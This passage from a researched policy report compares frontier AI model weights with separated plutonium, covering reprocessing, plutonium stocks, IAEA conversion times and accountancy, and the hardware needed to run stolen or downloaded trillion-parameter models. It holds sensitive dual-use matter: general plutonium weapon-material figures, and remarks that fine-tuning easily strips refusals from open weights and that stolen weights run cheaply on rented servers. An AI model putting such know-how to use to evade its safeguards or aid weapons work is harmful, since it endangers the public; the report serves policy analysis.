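# Frontier AI model weights compared with separated plutonium

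## What are separated plutonium and model weights, and why are they compared?

Separated plutonium is plutonium that a chemical plant has extracted from used nuclear reactor fuel. Civil programmes make it for fuel, and weapons programmes for bombs. Model weights are the numbers produced by training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. They determine what the model can do and are stored in a file. Some AI researchers and policy writers have compared the two because, in each case, a long and expensive process has reached the point where someone else could take the result and use it. If the two are similar enough, some of the rules governments have developed for plutonium might carry over to AI.

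### From uranium to plutonium

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Uranium-235 is fissile, meaning that even slow neutrons can split it. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Most power reactors need a slightly higher share of uranium-235, so an enrichment plant raises it to a few per cent before a factory makes the fuel.

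Plutonium forms inside the running reactor, when neutrons strike uranium-238. The IAEA (2022), the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, describes the reaction in its safeguards glossary. The nucleus captures a neutron and then emits two beta particles, and each emission turns a neutron into a proton:

uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

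Plutonium-239 is fissile too. Only traces of plutonium occur in nature, so anyone who wants a useful amount has to make it or get it from someone who did.

When the operator removes the fuel after a few years, plutonium makes up about 1% of the heavy metal and is very hard to get at. A typical fuel assembly from a large power reactor holds roughly half a tonne of uranium and about 5 kg of plutonium, spread through ceramic pellets in a bundle of metal rods some four metres long. The fuel also contains fission products such as caesium-137, whose penetrating radiation can give an unshielded person a fatal dose within minutes. Newly removed fuel gives off so much heat that operators keep it under water for years. A thief would need a crane, a heavy shielded cask and a vehicle to carry it, and the stolen fuel could not be used in a bomb without further processing.

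Reprocessing removes these obstacles. Operators working by remote control behind thick shielding cut up the rods and dissolve the fuel in hot nitric acid. They then mix the solution with an organic solvent that takes up the uranium and plutonium and leaves nearly all the fission products in the acid. A further chemical step separates the plutonium from the solvent, leaving the uranium behind. The operators usually turn the plutonium solution into an oxide powder. A speaker in Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history archive, says that during the war each reactor run made tiny amounts of plutonium, which chemists extracted with acids, and that it took years of running reactors to collect the roughly thirteen pounds (6 kg) needed for a bomb.

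Separated plutonium powder is easier to carry than the used fuel it comes from. It gives off mostly alpha particles, which a glove stops, so a worker can carry a sealed can of it, though it is very harmful to anyone who breathes it in. It is also compact because it is no longer diluted in the fuel. As metal, 8 kg would fill less than half a litre. The IAEA estimates that making bomb parts would take months from plutonium in used fuel, which it classes as "irradiated", but weeks or days from separated plutonium, which it classes as "unirradiated".

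The holder of separated plutonium still has to convert the powder to metal, shape the metal, and build the explosives and other parts around it to make a bomb. Plenty of separated plutonium is meant for peaceful use, since factories can mix plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make reactor fuel. Most of the rules exist because the material has both uses. A lecturer in an autumn 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare course explains that people can repurpose the equipment and materials of the fuel cycle for weapons.

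### How much plutonium there is

At the start of 2025, the world held about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. About 140 tonnes of this was in weapons or available for them.

IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* adds up governments' own declarations and puts the civil stock at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, some 5 tonnes more than a year before. Only about 146 tonnes were under international safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the IAEA or by Euratom, the European nuclear authority. The other 232 tonnes are covered by various promises not to use the material for military purposes.

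Dividing these figures by 8 kg gives a sense of scale. The IAEA calls 8 kg a "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is larger than the wartime thirteen pounds because it allows for losses in processing.

| Stock at the start of 2025 | Tonnes | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| All separated plutonium | 570 | about 71,000 |
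| In weapons or available for them | 140 | about 17,500 |
| Declared civil | 379 | about 47,000 |
| Declared civil, under international safeguards | 146 | about 18,000 |
| Declared civil, outside international safeguards | 232 | about 29,000 |

The civil stock grew by 5 tonnes during 2024, and that increase alone equals more than 600 significant quantities. These figures only convert weight and do not predict how many weapons will be made. The IAEA uses the same 8 kg per significant quantity for plutonium of almost any isotopic mix, excluding only material that is at least 80% plutonium-238.

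The term "civil" is also used loosely. The United States declares 49.4 tonnes as civil, but the IPFM believes that most of it is still in weapon components. Some other plutonium counts as unavailable for weapons without being civil, such as 25 tonnes of weapon-origin material that Russia pledged not to use under a 2010 agreement with the United States. Russia formally left that agreement in October 2025.

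The gap in safeguards exists because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, but does not require this of the five states it recognises as having them. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, and inspectors cover all of it, including the 35.8 tonnes it keeps in Britain and France. Britain's 116.8 tonnes, the largest civil stock in the world, and Russia's 66.1 tonnes are not on the IPFM's list of safeguarded material. France's 99.25 tonnes are on the list only because Euratom inspects them.

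### From data to weights

The AI chain begins with data and chips. What it produces is easiest to see in a very small case, which Geoffrey Hinton went through in *AI* (2025), an episode of The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart. Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models. Such a network consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another, and each connection has a strength. Take a unit that should respond to a vertical edge in a picture. It receives the brightness of three pixels on the left and three on the right. Give the left-hand connections a strength of +1 and the right-hand ones −1, and let the unit add up brightness times strength:

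- If all six pixels have brightness 1, the sum is 3 − 3 = 0, and the unit stays off.
- If the left three have brightness 1 and the right three 0, the sum is 3, and the unit switches on.

Those six strengths are weights. A second layer of units can combine edges into a pointed shape that might be a beak, and later layers can combine beaks and other features into a bird.

In a real network, nobody sets the strengths by hand. Training starts from random numbers. A program runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and moves to the next example. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict the next word. Hinton says in the Nobel Foundation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, that people write the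 learning program, but the finished system "has extracted its structure from the data". Developers then train the model further to make it useful and to make it refuse dangerous requests, and the refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else.

The resulting file is a set of very large tables of numbers, with no sentences or rules in it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The file and a short program that describes how the units connect make up the whole model. Running the model to get outputs is called inference. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the numbers in the tables to get a likely next word, and repeats the process for each word after that.

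Inference takes far less computation than training, which is why the file is worth so much. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and inference takes about two per weight for every token the model reads or writes. If the trillion-weight model learns from 20 trillion tokens and uses all its weights each time, training takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶, operations. Producing an answer of a thousand tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵, some sixty billion times fewer. The developer pays for training once, and also pays for the data and for the research and failed experiments behind the training recipe. Anyone with a copy of the file benefits from this spending without repeating it. Dario Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, makes the same point about models that anyone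 may download: they cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". Amodei heads Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its own models closed.

The weights file does not include the training data or recipe, so its holder cannot use it to repeat the training from the start. Separated plutonium is fairly similar in this respect, since having it does not give someone the reactor needed to produce more.

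### Where the two chains line up

| Nuclear chain | AI chain |
|---|---|
| Uranium mining, enrichment and fuel-making | Collection of data, purchase of chips |
| Irradiation in a reactor | Training |
| Used fuel: plutonium present, but dilute, hot and intensely radioactive | No physical counterpart |
| Reprocessing | No physical counterpart |
| Separated plutonium | Model weights |
| Conversion to metal, assembly of a bomb | Inference, with or without further training, and use |

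A country can run reactors for decades and leave its plutonium in used fuel, where intense radiation deters theft even without guards. AI training has no comparable intermediate stage, because it produces a file of weights that is ready to use.

The owners of the strongest models restrict most people's access to them. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, explains that users can reach closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anthropic, for instance, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. A downloaded model comes without those filters, and its developer cannot revoke access to it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection once it is downloaded, because researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain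 a safe open model to comply. In AI, the nearest equivalent to reprocessing is the release or theft of a model's weights, which requires no chemical plant and can be as simple as an upload.

### Hinton's argument

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Hinton, in a January 2025 interview with Curt Jaimungal, *Why the Godfather of AI Now Fears His Creation* (Theories of Everything, 2025). He argues that small states and groups don't have atomic bombs because fissile material is hard to make. In AI, the equivalent of fissile material is a large model that has already been through very expensive training. A small group could never pay for that training but could afford to adapt a finished model, so releasing the weights removes the main constraint.

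Hinton had held the underlying view for some time. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, had earlier reported that he urged regulators at a Toronto conference to stop the open release of large models. In the Nobel interview he called such releases "crazy" because people can fine-tune a large model (train it a little further) for their own purposes. He was thinking of cyber-attacks and the design of viruses, where "one crazy person can cause endless chaos".

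Others make the comparison more bluntly. Irma Arguello, writing for the non-proliferation organisation NPSGlobal, calls weights the "fissile core" of AI and describes their release as a direct transfer of operational power, with no kill switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, talks about weapons rather than the material for them. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports his warning that this could happen within a year. Hinton's comparison is more careful because it allows that someone with the material would still have to do some work before causing harm.

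The way inspectors work supports the nuclear half of the argument. When the IAEA estimates how fast a state could turn plutonium into bomb parts, it assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else. This shows that the agency treats the material as the main thing to monitor. The assumption is deliberately cautious, though, and is not evidence that the rest of a bomb is easy to build.

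The AI side of the comparison depends on two further conditions. First, the model must be capable of serious harm. Many are not, whereas almost any separated plutonium can be used in a bomb. Second, no equally capable model can already be free to download. *Media Monitor* puts open models only a few months behind the best closed ones, so keeping one model's weights secret may delay a small group by only that long.

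People who favour open release mostly accept Hinton's account of what release does. Thinking Machines Lab (2026), in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which publishes the weights of its own models, agrees that release is irreversible and carries real risks of misuse. It still regards safe open models as public goods, because they put AI development in many hands. The blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from Astral Codex Ten, grants that open weights make gatekeeping impossible, and adds that they are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. The disagreement is over how dangerous a given model is and what the world loses by locking it up. (Some critics go further and reject nuclear comparisons for AI altogether.)

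Calling weights the fissile material of AI in fact makes several claims at once, and they can come apart:

- Readiness: someone who gets hold of the weights has little left to do before they can cause harm, as with plutonium that is already out of the fuel.
- Countability: there is a sensible unit for weights, as there is for plutonium, and an inspector could notice that some had gone missing.
- Theft: owners can guard the file about as well as a plutonium store, and would find out if a thief had been in.
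- Ageing: the danger lasts. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so waiting is no answer to it.
- Disposal: an owner who no longer wants the stock, or regrets having let it out, can get rid of it for good.
- Withholding: other countries and companies can have the benefits, as they can buy reactor fuel and electricity, without ever holding the dangerous product.
- Custody: a stock can sit with an international body, or under several locks, so that no single owner can use it alone.

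## Once someone holds the stock, how much work is left before it can do harm?

Hinton's comparison treats both plutonium and weights as the result of a finished process, but a holder of either may still have work to do before it can cause harm. The IAEA publishes estimates of that work for plutonium. Nobody publishes official estimates for weights, but people who run large open-weight models have reported enough about their equipment to make one.

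### Plutonium: days, weeks or months

The IAEA defines conversion time as the time a state would need to make the finished metal parts of a bomb, and it gives a figure for each starting material.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks, towards the lower end |
| Plutonium in unused mixed-oxide fuel or in scrap | 1 to 3 weeks, towards the upper end |
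| Plutonium in used fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months |

For oxide powder, the usual product of civil reprocessing, the relevant figure is a week or a little more.

These times apply to a state that already has the conversion and manufacturing plants, has had its staff practise on dummy parts made of a substitute material, and has built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The IAEA leaves out the time needed to move the material to the plant and assemble the bomb. An earlier edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) adds that the state is following a plan designed to succeed before anyone notices.

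The IAEA makes these pessimistic assumptions because it uses conversion times to decide how often to inspect a stock. In 2001 it aimed to detect a loss of separated plutonium within one month and a loss of plutonium in used fuel within three months. If it planned around an unprepared state, its inspectors would arrive too late to catch a prepared one.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, checked the shortest estimate, 7 to 10 days, against the wartime record. The makers of the Hiroshima bomb had finished its non-nuclear parts before they had all the uranium, which is the situation the IAEA assumes. From production and shipping dates, Cochran calculated that the Los Alamos laboratory made the last uranium parts in nine days or less. This is one case, and it involved uranium rather than plutonium, but it makes the estimate believable for a well-prepared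 state. Cochran thought three weeks was too long an estimate for oxide, since such a state could turn it into metal within days. The paper also criticises the one-month detection goal because it is longer than the conversion time and still too short for diplomacy to stop a bomb.

The estimate for used fuel applies only if the state already has a reprocessing plant. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which found that a state could build a small, crude plant in four to six months. Starting with separated plutonium therefore saves a state without a plant roughly half a year.

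An unprepared holder has far more to do. The simplest type of bomb, used at Hiroshima, works with highly enriched uranium but not with plutonium, according to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997). Plutonium needs a bomb that uses explosives to compress the metal, which is harder to build. The holder needs a working design, matching explosives and electronics, a workshop fit for a toxic and radioactive metal, and people skilled in each of these areas. Los Alamos had some of the best physicists in the world, and it took from its opening in spring 1943 until July 1945 to test its first plutonium bomb. Later programmes knew that it could be done, but every known nuclear weapon has still come from a state.

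### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

Some people argue that the mix of isotopes in most civil plutonium makes it impractical for bombs. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons and turns into heavier isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240. Weapons programmes take the fuel out early and get plutonium that is about 93% plutonium-239, which American officials call weapons-grade. Power companies leave it in for years, because that yields more electricity, and end up with less than 80%, which the officials call reactor-grade.

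The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report, a US government study of international control of atomic energy, treated this difference as a possible safeguard. If the unwanted isotopes spoiled plutonium for bombs but not for fuel, a "denatured" stock would be fairly safe to hold. Anyone who wanted a weapon would have to undo the denaturing first, which would give other countries time to react. The report hedged the idea, and some leading scientists already doubted it.

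In a 1997 statement, the US Department of Energy rejected the claim that reactor-grade plutonium can't be used in a bomb, though it accepted that the extra isotopes cause problems. Plutonium-240 emits stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, so the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has split. Plutonium-238 produces heat, and americium-241, which builds up as the plutonium ages, emits penetrating radiation that endangers the people handling it. The department considered the heat and radiation manageable even for a non-state group. It also concluded that even if the chain reaction started at the worst possible moment, a fairly simple bomb would still explode with a force of one or a few kilotons, and its radius of destruction would be about a third of that at Hiroshima.

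People often cite a nuclear test as proof that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in a bomb. The US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* confirms that the United States exploded a device made with such plutonium in Nevada in 1962, with a yield below 20 kilotons. The government declassified the fact in 1977. Jones (2013) observes in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used* that the test should have settled the matter, but its details have caused some of the fiercest argument. The government has not published the exact mix of isotopes, and in 1962 American officials used "reactor-grade" more broadly than they do now, including material with 80 to 93% plutonium-239 that they now call "fuel-grade". The published facts therefore do not show how closely the test material resembled the plutonium that power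 reactors produce today.

Dissenters have emphasised this gap. *Proving a Negative*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, calls the official claim politically driven and says that most of the experts who might have disputed it worked in the weapons programme, where secrecy rules kept them quiet. George Stanford, a reactor physicist, argues in The Science Council's *Bombs, reprocessing and reactor grade plutonium* that the widespread worry is "overblown". Alexander DeVolpi, another sceptical physicist, has written about the long dispute over "weaponizability".

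Jones's book *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (2018) uses unclassified sources to answer the dissenters. Jones blames part of the nuclear industry for sustaining their belief so that it could keep using plutonium as fuel, and argues that this has made bomb material easy for many states without nuclear weapons to obtain.

The dissenters' best evidence comes from the Department of Energy itself. The department acknowledges that every state with plutonium weapons chose to make weapons-grade material for them, and that in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium. Governments would not spend so much if the grade made no difference.

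That evidence shows what a state prefers when it has a choice. Someone who has stolen or diverted reactor-grade plutonium may have no choice, so the minimum yield matters more to them. The Department's argument about minimum yield rests on physics and would hold without the 1962 test. The Department cites a classified report from the Livermore weapons laboratory, so outsiders cannot check all of the argument, which has probably prolonged the dispute. Still, the official position is stronger. Reactor-grade material makes a bomb harder to design and unpleasant to build, but it does not add another stage as large as reprocessing.

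### What the holder of a weights file still needs

A weights file does nothing until someone runs it on a computer. The largest requirement is chips with enough fast memory to hold the whole file. A server with eight such chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as several electric ovens. Supplying that much power isn't an obstacle for one server, but it becomes one for thousands.

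The holder next needs serving software, which loads the weights onto the chips and runs users' requests through them. For open-weight models, this software is free and easy to get. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a large Chinese model, lists one command to install the software and another to start the model. Those commands depend on work that other people have already done. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the design of the model's predecessor broke with convention "in almost every place a serving stack has assumptions". The software was ready on release day because its programmers had worked with Moonshot and the chip-maker Nvidia. Someone who stole a closed model with an equally unusual design would get no such help, and unless they also stole the developer's own code, they would need skilled programmers to write a replacement.

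The holder also needs tools if the model is to do more than produce text. These are ordinary programs that let the model run commands, browse the web and keep notes over a long task. Good free versions exist and work with many different models.

A model's safeguards are a small obstacle to someone who holds the weights, because the filters are not part of the weights and a little retraining can undo the refusals. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) concludes that once a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse or enforce limits on its answers.

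### Fitting a model into memory

Take a model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at one byte each:

- The file takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1,000 GB.
- Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB.
- The model fits, with 128 GB to spare.

The spare memory matters because a model stores intermediate results for all the text in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, a page for a slimmed-down version of a trillion-parameter model, describes a case where too little memory is left over. The original model takes up about 555 GB at four bits (half a byte) per weight. Four H200 GPUs hold 564 GB, which leaves about 9 GB, too little for useful work. The slimmed-down version merges parts of the model to reduce its size to 422 GB.

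The strongest open-weight models are now larger than this. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 66.4% for Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July and has the same number of parameters, so the hardware people have used for K3 is a good guide to what K3.1 Pro needs.

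Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, downloaded K3 and measured it at 1,561 GB. Most of the weights take up four bits each, which would come to 1,400 GB, and the rest comes from parts that Moonshot stores more precisely. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running AI models, K3 barely fits into one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. vLLM's instructions for running the model, *Kimi K3* (2026), also give a configuration with two H200 servers.

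On 28 July 2026, the day after the weights came out, Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips in four servers, a setup below the official minimum, at a rental price of $64 an hour. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. This was a single run, and Hyperstack has an interest in making it look easy, but at that price, renting the servers for a day would cost about $1,500, which many individuals could pay.

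Compression can further reduce the hardware needed. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of K3 at 2.5 bits per weight and fits it into one eight-chip H200 server. quochuydev's *Kimi K2.5*, a personal page about an earlier trillion-parameter model, lists a version of about 247 GB that can run partly from ordinary memory or disk. Such a version is slow and makes more mistakes, but it would run on an expensive desktop computer.

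K3 needs many chips to answer even one question because the whole model has to stay loaded. It uses only a small part of itself for each token, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* puts at 104 billion parameters, but each token may use a different part. At two operations per parameter, a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, which one modern chip could in principle do in under a second. But the chips holding the model must keep exchanging results. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 arrangements of chips and network settings. On average, communication took 89% of the time, and the slowest arrangement took nearly 16 times as long as the fastest. A pile of gaming cards with the same total memory would therefore be a poor substitute for a proper server.

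### How many copies can run at once

One loaded file can serve many conversations side by side, as long as there is working memory for each. Suppose that an AI agent on a long task needs 5 GB. In the trillion-parameter example, the 128 GB left over has room for about 25 agents. The number then grows with the number of servers:

| Servers | Chips | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | about 25 |
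| 40 | 320 | about 1,000 |
| 400 | 3,200 | about 10,000 |

The 5 GB figure is an assumption, and real needs vary widely with the model and the length of the task. Whatever the figure, the holder can copy the file for free but needs another server for each additional group of agents. At Hyperstack's price, which works out to $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 agents would cost about $154,000 a day.

Operators also have to choose between speed for each user and total output. On 16 Nvidia GB300 chips, vLLM ran K3 at up to 370 tokens a second for a single user. Setups that serve one user this fast produce fewer tokens in total than setups designed for many users, which is partly why Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a model that can run on 16.

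### Harms that need few queries, and harms that need many copies

How much of this hardware a thief needs depends on the intended use, and getting advice on making a weapon takes very little. A million tokens is as much text as seven or eight books, and K3 at its fastest could write that in about 45 minutes. Even a compressed model on a slow machine could answer a few dozen questions in a day. Pan and Cheng quote OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4, which found that a key risk was how quickly the model could supply information that is public but hard to find. They were writing in April 2025, when strong models seemed to have become cheap to run locally. The best open models have since become too large for small machines, but renting hardware for a day is enough for this kind of use.

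When a model provides only advice, most of the remaining work is physical. A person who wants to make a biological weapon must obtain the organism or its genetic material, grow it without killing it or falling ill, and find a way to spread it. Much of this depends on practical skill learned through failed attempts. A model can help explain the failures and may shorten the learning considerably, but someone still has to do the laboratory work. These steps also give others a chance to intervene, for instance when a company that makes DNA to order checks what a customer is requesting. Advice helps a would-be nuclear bomb maker less, because they would still need to obtain plutonium.

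Hacking is different because the model's output can do the damage directly. An agent with the right tools and an internet connection can look for a weakness in a system, write code to exploit it and run that code. To attack thousands of organisations at once, the holder needs many agents, and therefore many servers. But a few agents might find a flaw in a program that millions of people use, and an ordinary script could then exploit it everywhere.

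Automated research probably needs the most further work. Thousands of agents developing new weapons or better AI models would need computers to run on, and their experiments would need laboratories or still more computers. A government with large data centres could start soon after it got the weights. A small group would first have to obtain the computers, and a rental company would have reason to ask questions about an order for 3,200 chips. For this reason, some proposals would control chips rather than weights.

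Hinton's argument is about small groups, which can afford only some of these uses. With one or a few rented servers, they can get advice, attack a limited number of targets and retrain a modest model, but they cannot run a whole workforce of agents.

The weights file itself needs no further fabrication. Moonshot improved K3 by training it further, but K3 worked without that. The IAEA allows 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, assuming everything else is ready. Under the same assumption, the holder of the weights only has to copy the file and load it. Copying K3 over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours, and Hyperstack needed another eleven minutes to load it. Without that assumption the difference grows, because the holder of the weights can rent what is missing, while the holder of the plutonium must still design and build the rest of a bomb.

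The file of weights is a finished model, but how close it is to a finished weapon depends on the harm. For hacking, it is very close. For biological weapons, the model can answer questions much as an expert would, for as long as someone keeps asking, but that person still has to make the weapon.

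## Can the stock be counted, and would a shortfall show?

To find out whether any plutonium is missing, inspectors start with the plant's accounts. The method, material accountancy, works much like a shop's stocktake, and the IAEA sums it up in one equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg. It should then hold 450 kg. If the operator measures 447 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements, because an operator who had taken plutonium could also have falsified the records.

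When the plutonium sits in sealed, numbered cans, the balance should be exactly zero, and inspectors look into any other result. A reprocessing plant is harder to check. Plutonium runs through it as liquid and powder, sticks to the equipment and ends up in the waste, and no instrument measures it perfectly. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% in the balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant, 4% at a scrap store and 25% at a waste store. The result is therefore almost never zero, and inspectors have to decide how large it must be before they raise an alarm.

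### Is 8 kg the right amount to look for?

Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Outside experts advising the IAEA proposed the agency's detection goals in 1977. Cochran notes that the experts offered these goals as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

Cochran also reports a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the figure about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg. The group estimated that a highly skilled maker could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. A maker with little skill who wanted 20 kilotons, about the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, would need about 6 kg.

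Eight kilograms is thus a reasonable estimate of what a beginner would need for a bomb of wartime size, allowing for some waste. But the figure is supposed to mark the amount at which a bomb can't be ruled out, and by that standard the critics have the better case. The dispute makes little practical difference at a large reprocessing plant, where accountancy can't reliably detect the loss of even 8 kg.

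### A plant that separates eight tonnes a year

Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. At about 1% plutonium, that comes to 8,000 kg. If the operator closes the balance once a year with an uncertainty of 1%, the calculation runs as follows:

- One standard deviation is 1% of 8,000 kg, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. Even if nobody has taken anything, the result will be more than 80 kg away from zero about one year in three.
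- To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.
- For a real loss to set off that alarm 95% of the time, it must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. That makes 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg, enough for some 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a figure of 246 kg for the same plant. Marvin Miller of MIT calculated it in 1990, presumably from a slightly smaller amount of plutonium.

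The same arithmetic gives the chance of an alarm for losses of other sizes:

| Plutonium actually missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

Stealing one bomb's worth of plutonium would hardly change the odds that a yearly balance shows a shortfall. To catch that loss 95% of the time, the operator would have to cut the balance's uncertainty from 1% to 0.03%.

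Lyman thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms, as air travellers have since the September 2001 attacks. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) are warier in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, because operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. A lower threshold would do little to catch the loss of a single bomb's worth (8 kg) anyway. Setting the alarm at 80 kg would raise the false-alarm rate to 16% and the chance of detecting such a loss only to 18%.

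### Closing the gap with cameras and weekly balances

More frequent balances help a great deal in theory. If the plant runs for 50 weeks, it handles 160 kg a week. One per cent of that is 1.6 kg, and 3.29 times that is 5.3 kg, so a sudden theft of 8 kg would show up. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators can't do it every week. They instead estimate what is inside the running equipment, a method called near-real-time accountancy. One instrument system at Rokkasho did this with an uncertainty of 6%, even for fairly pure solutions.

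Weekly balances are also weaker against a patient thief. Someone who took 160 grams a week would have 8 kg by the end of the year, and each week's loss would be a tenth of that week's standard deviation. Adding up the weekly results helps with random errors, which partly cancel out, but not with a badly calibrated instrument, which gives the same error every week.

Inspectors therefore also watch for plutonium being removed. They put seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and cameras at the fuel pool and at the passage to the cell where machines cut up the fuel. Much of a reprocessing plant is too crowded with pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to work. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, recommended in 2009 that inspectors also make random inspections at short notice. Kuperman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that this had not happened.

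Cochran concludes that a country with a large plant could divert 8 kg of plutonium in about a month with little risk of detection unless someone informed on it. That estimate is a fair judgement of the accounts alone, but it is based on measurement error and leaves out cameras and seals, so it probably understates the chance of detection at a closely monitored plant.

### Tokai: plutonium stuck in the equipment

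Two well-documented discrepancies show how the method works in practice. The first arose at a mixed-oxide fuel factory that opened in Tokai, Japan, in 1988. Operators soon noticed powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. By 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. Officials told WISE, an anti-nuclear news service, that the missing material was dust in 17 gloveboxes.

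The operator's instruments measured the dust from outside the gloveboxes with an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg of the 69 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken a bomb's worth. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the matter public. Lyman reports that the operator then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 the operator announced that it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg.

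Tokai's older reprocessing plant had a larger discrepancy. In 2003 Japan said that, since 1977, the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than the used fuel it received should have contained. Japan later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. Operators also sometimes underestimate how much plutonium is stuck in a plant. The operator of a closed fuel factory at Cadarache in France expected to find about 8 kg, but workers collected 22 kg in the first two weeks of cleaning it out.

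### THORP: a leak that looked like a paperwork error

At the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in England, operators weighed dissolved fuel in two hanging tanks. In the summer of 2004 a pipe leading to one of the tanks began to crack, and liquid leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell until April 2005. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, put the leak at 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. Lyman gives 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Both plutonium estimates equal at least 20 significant quantities.

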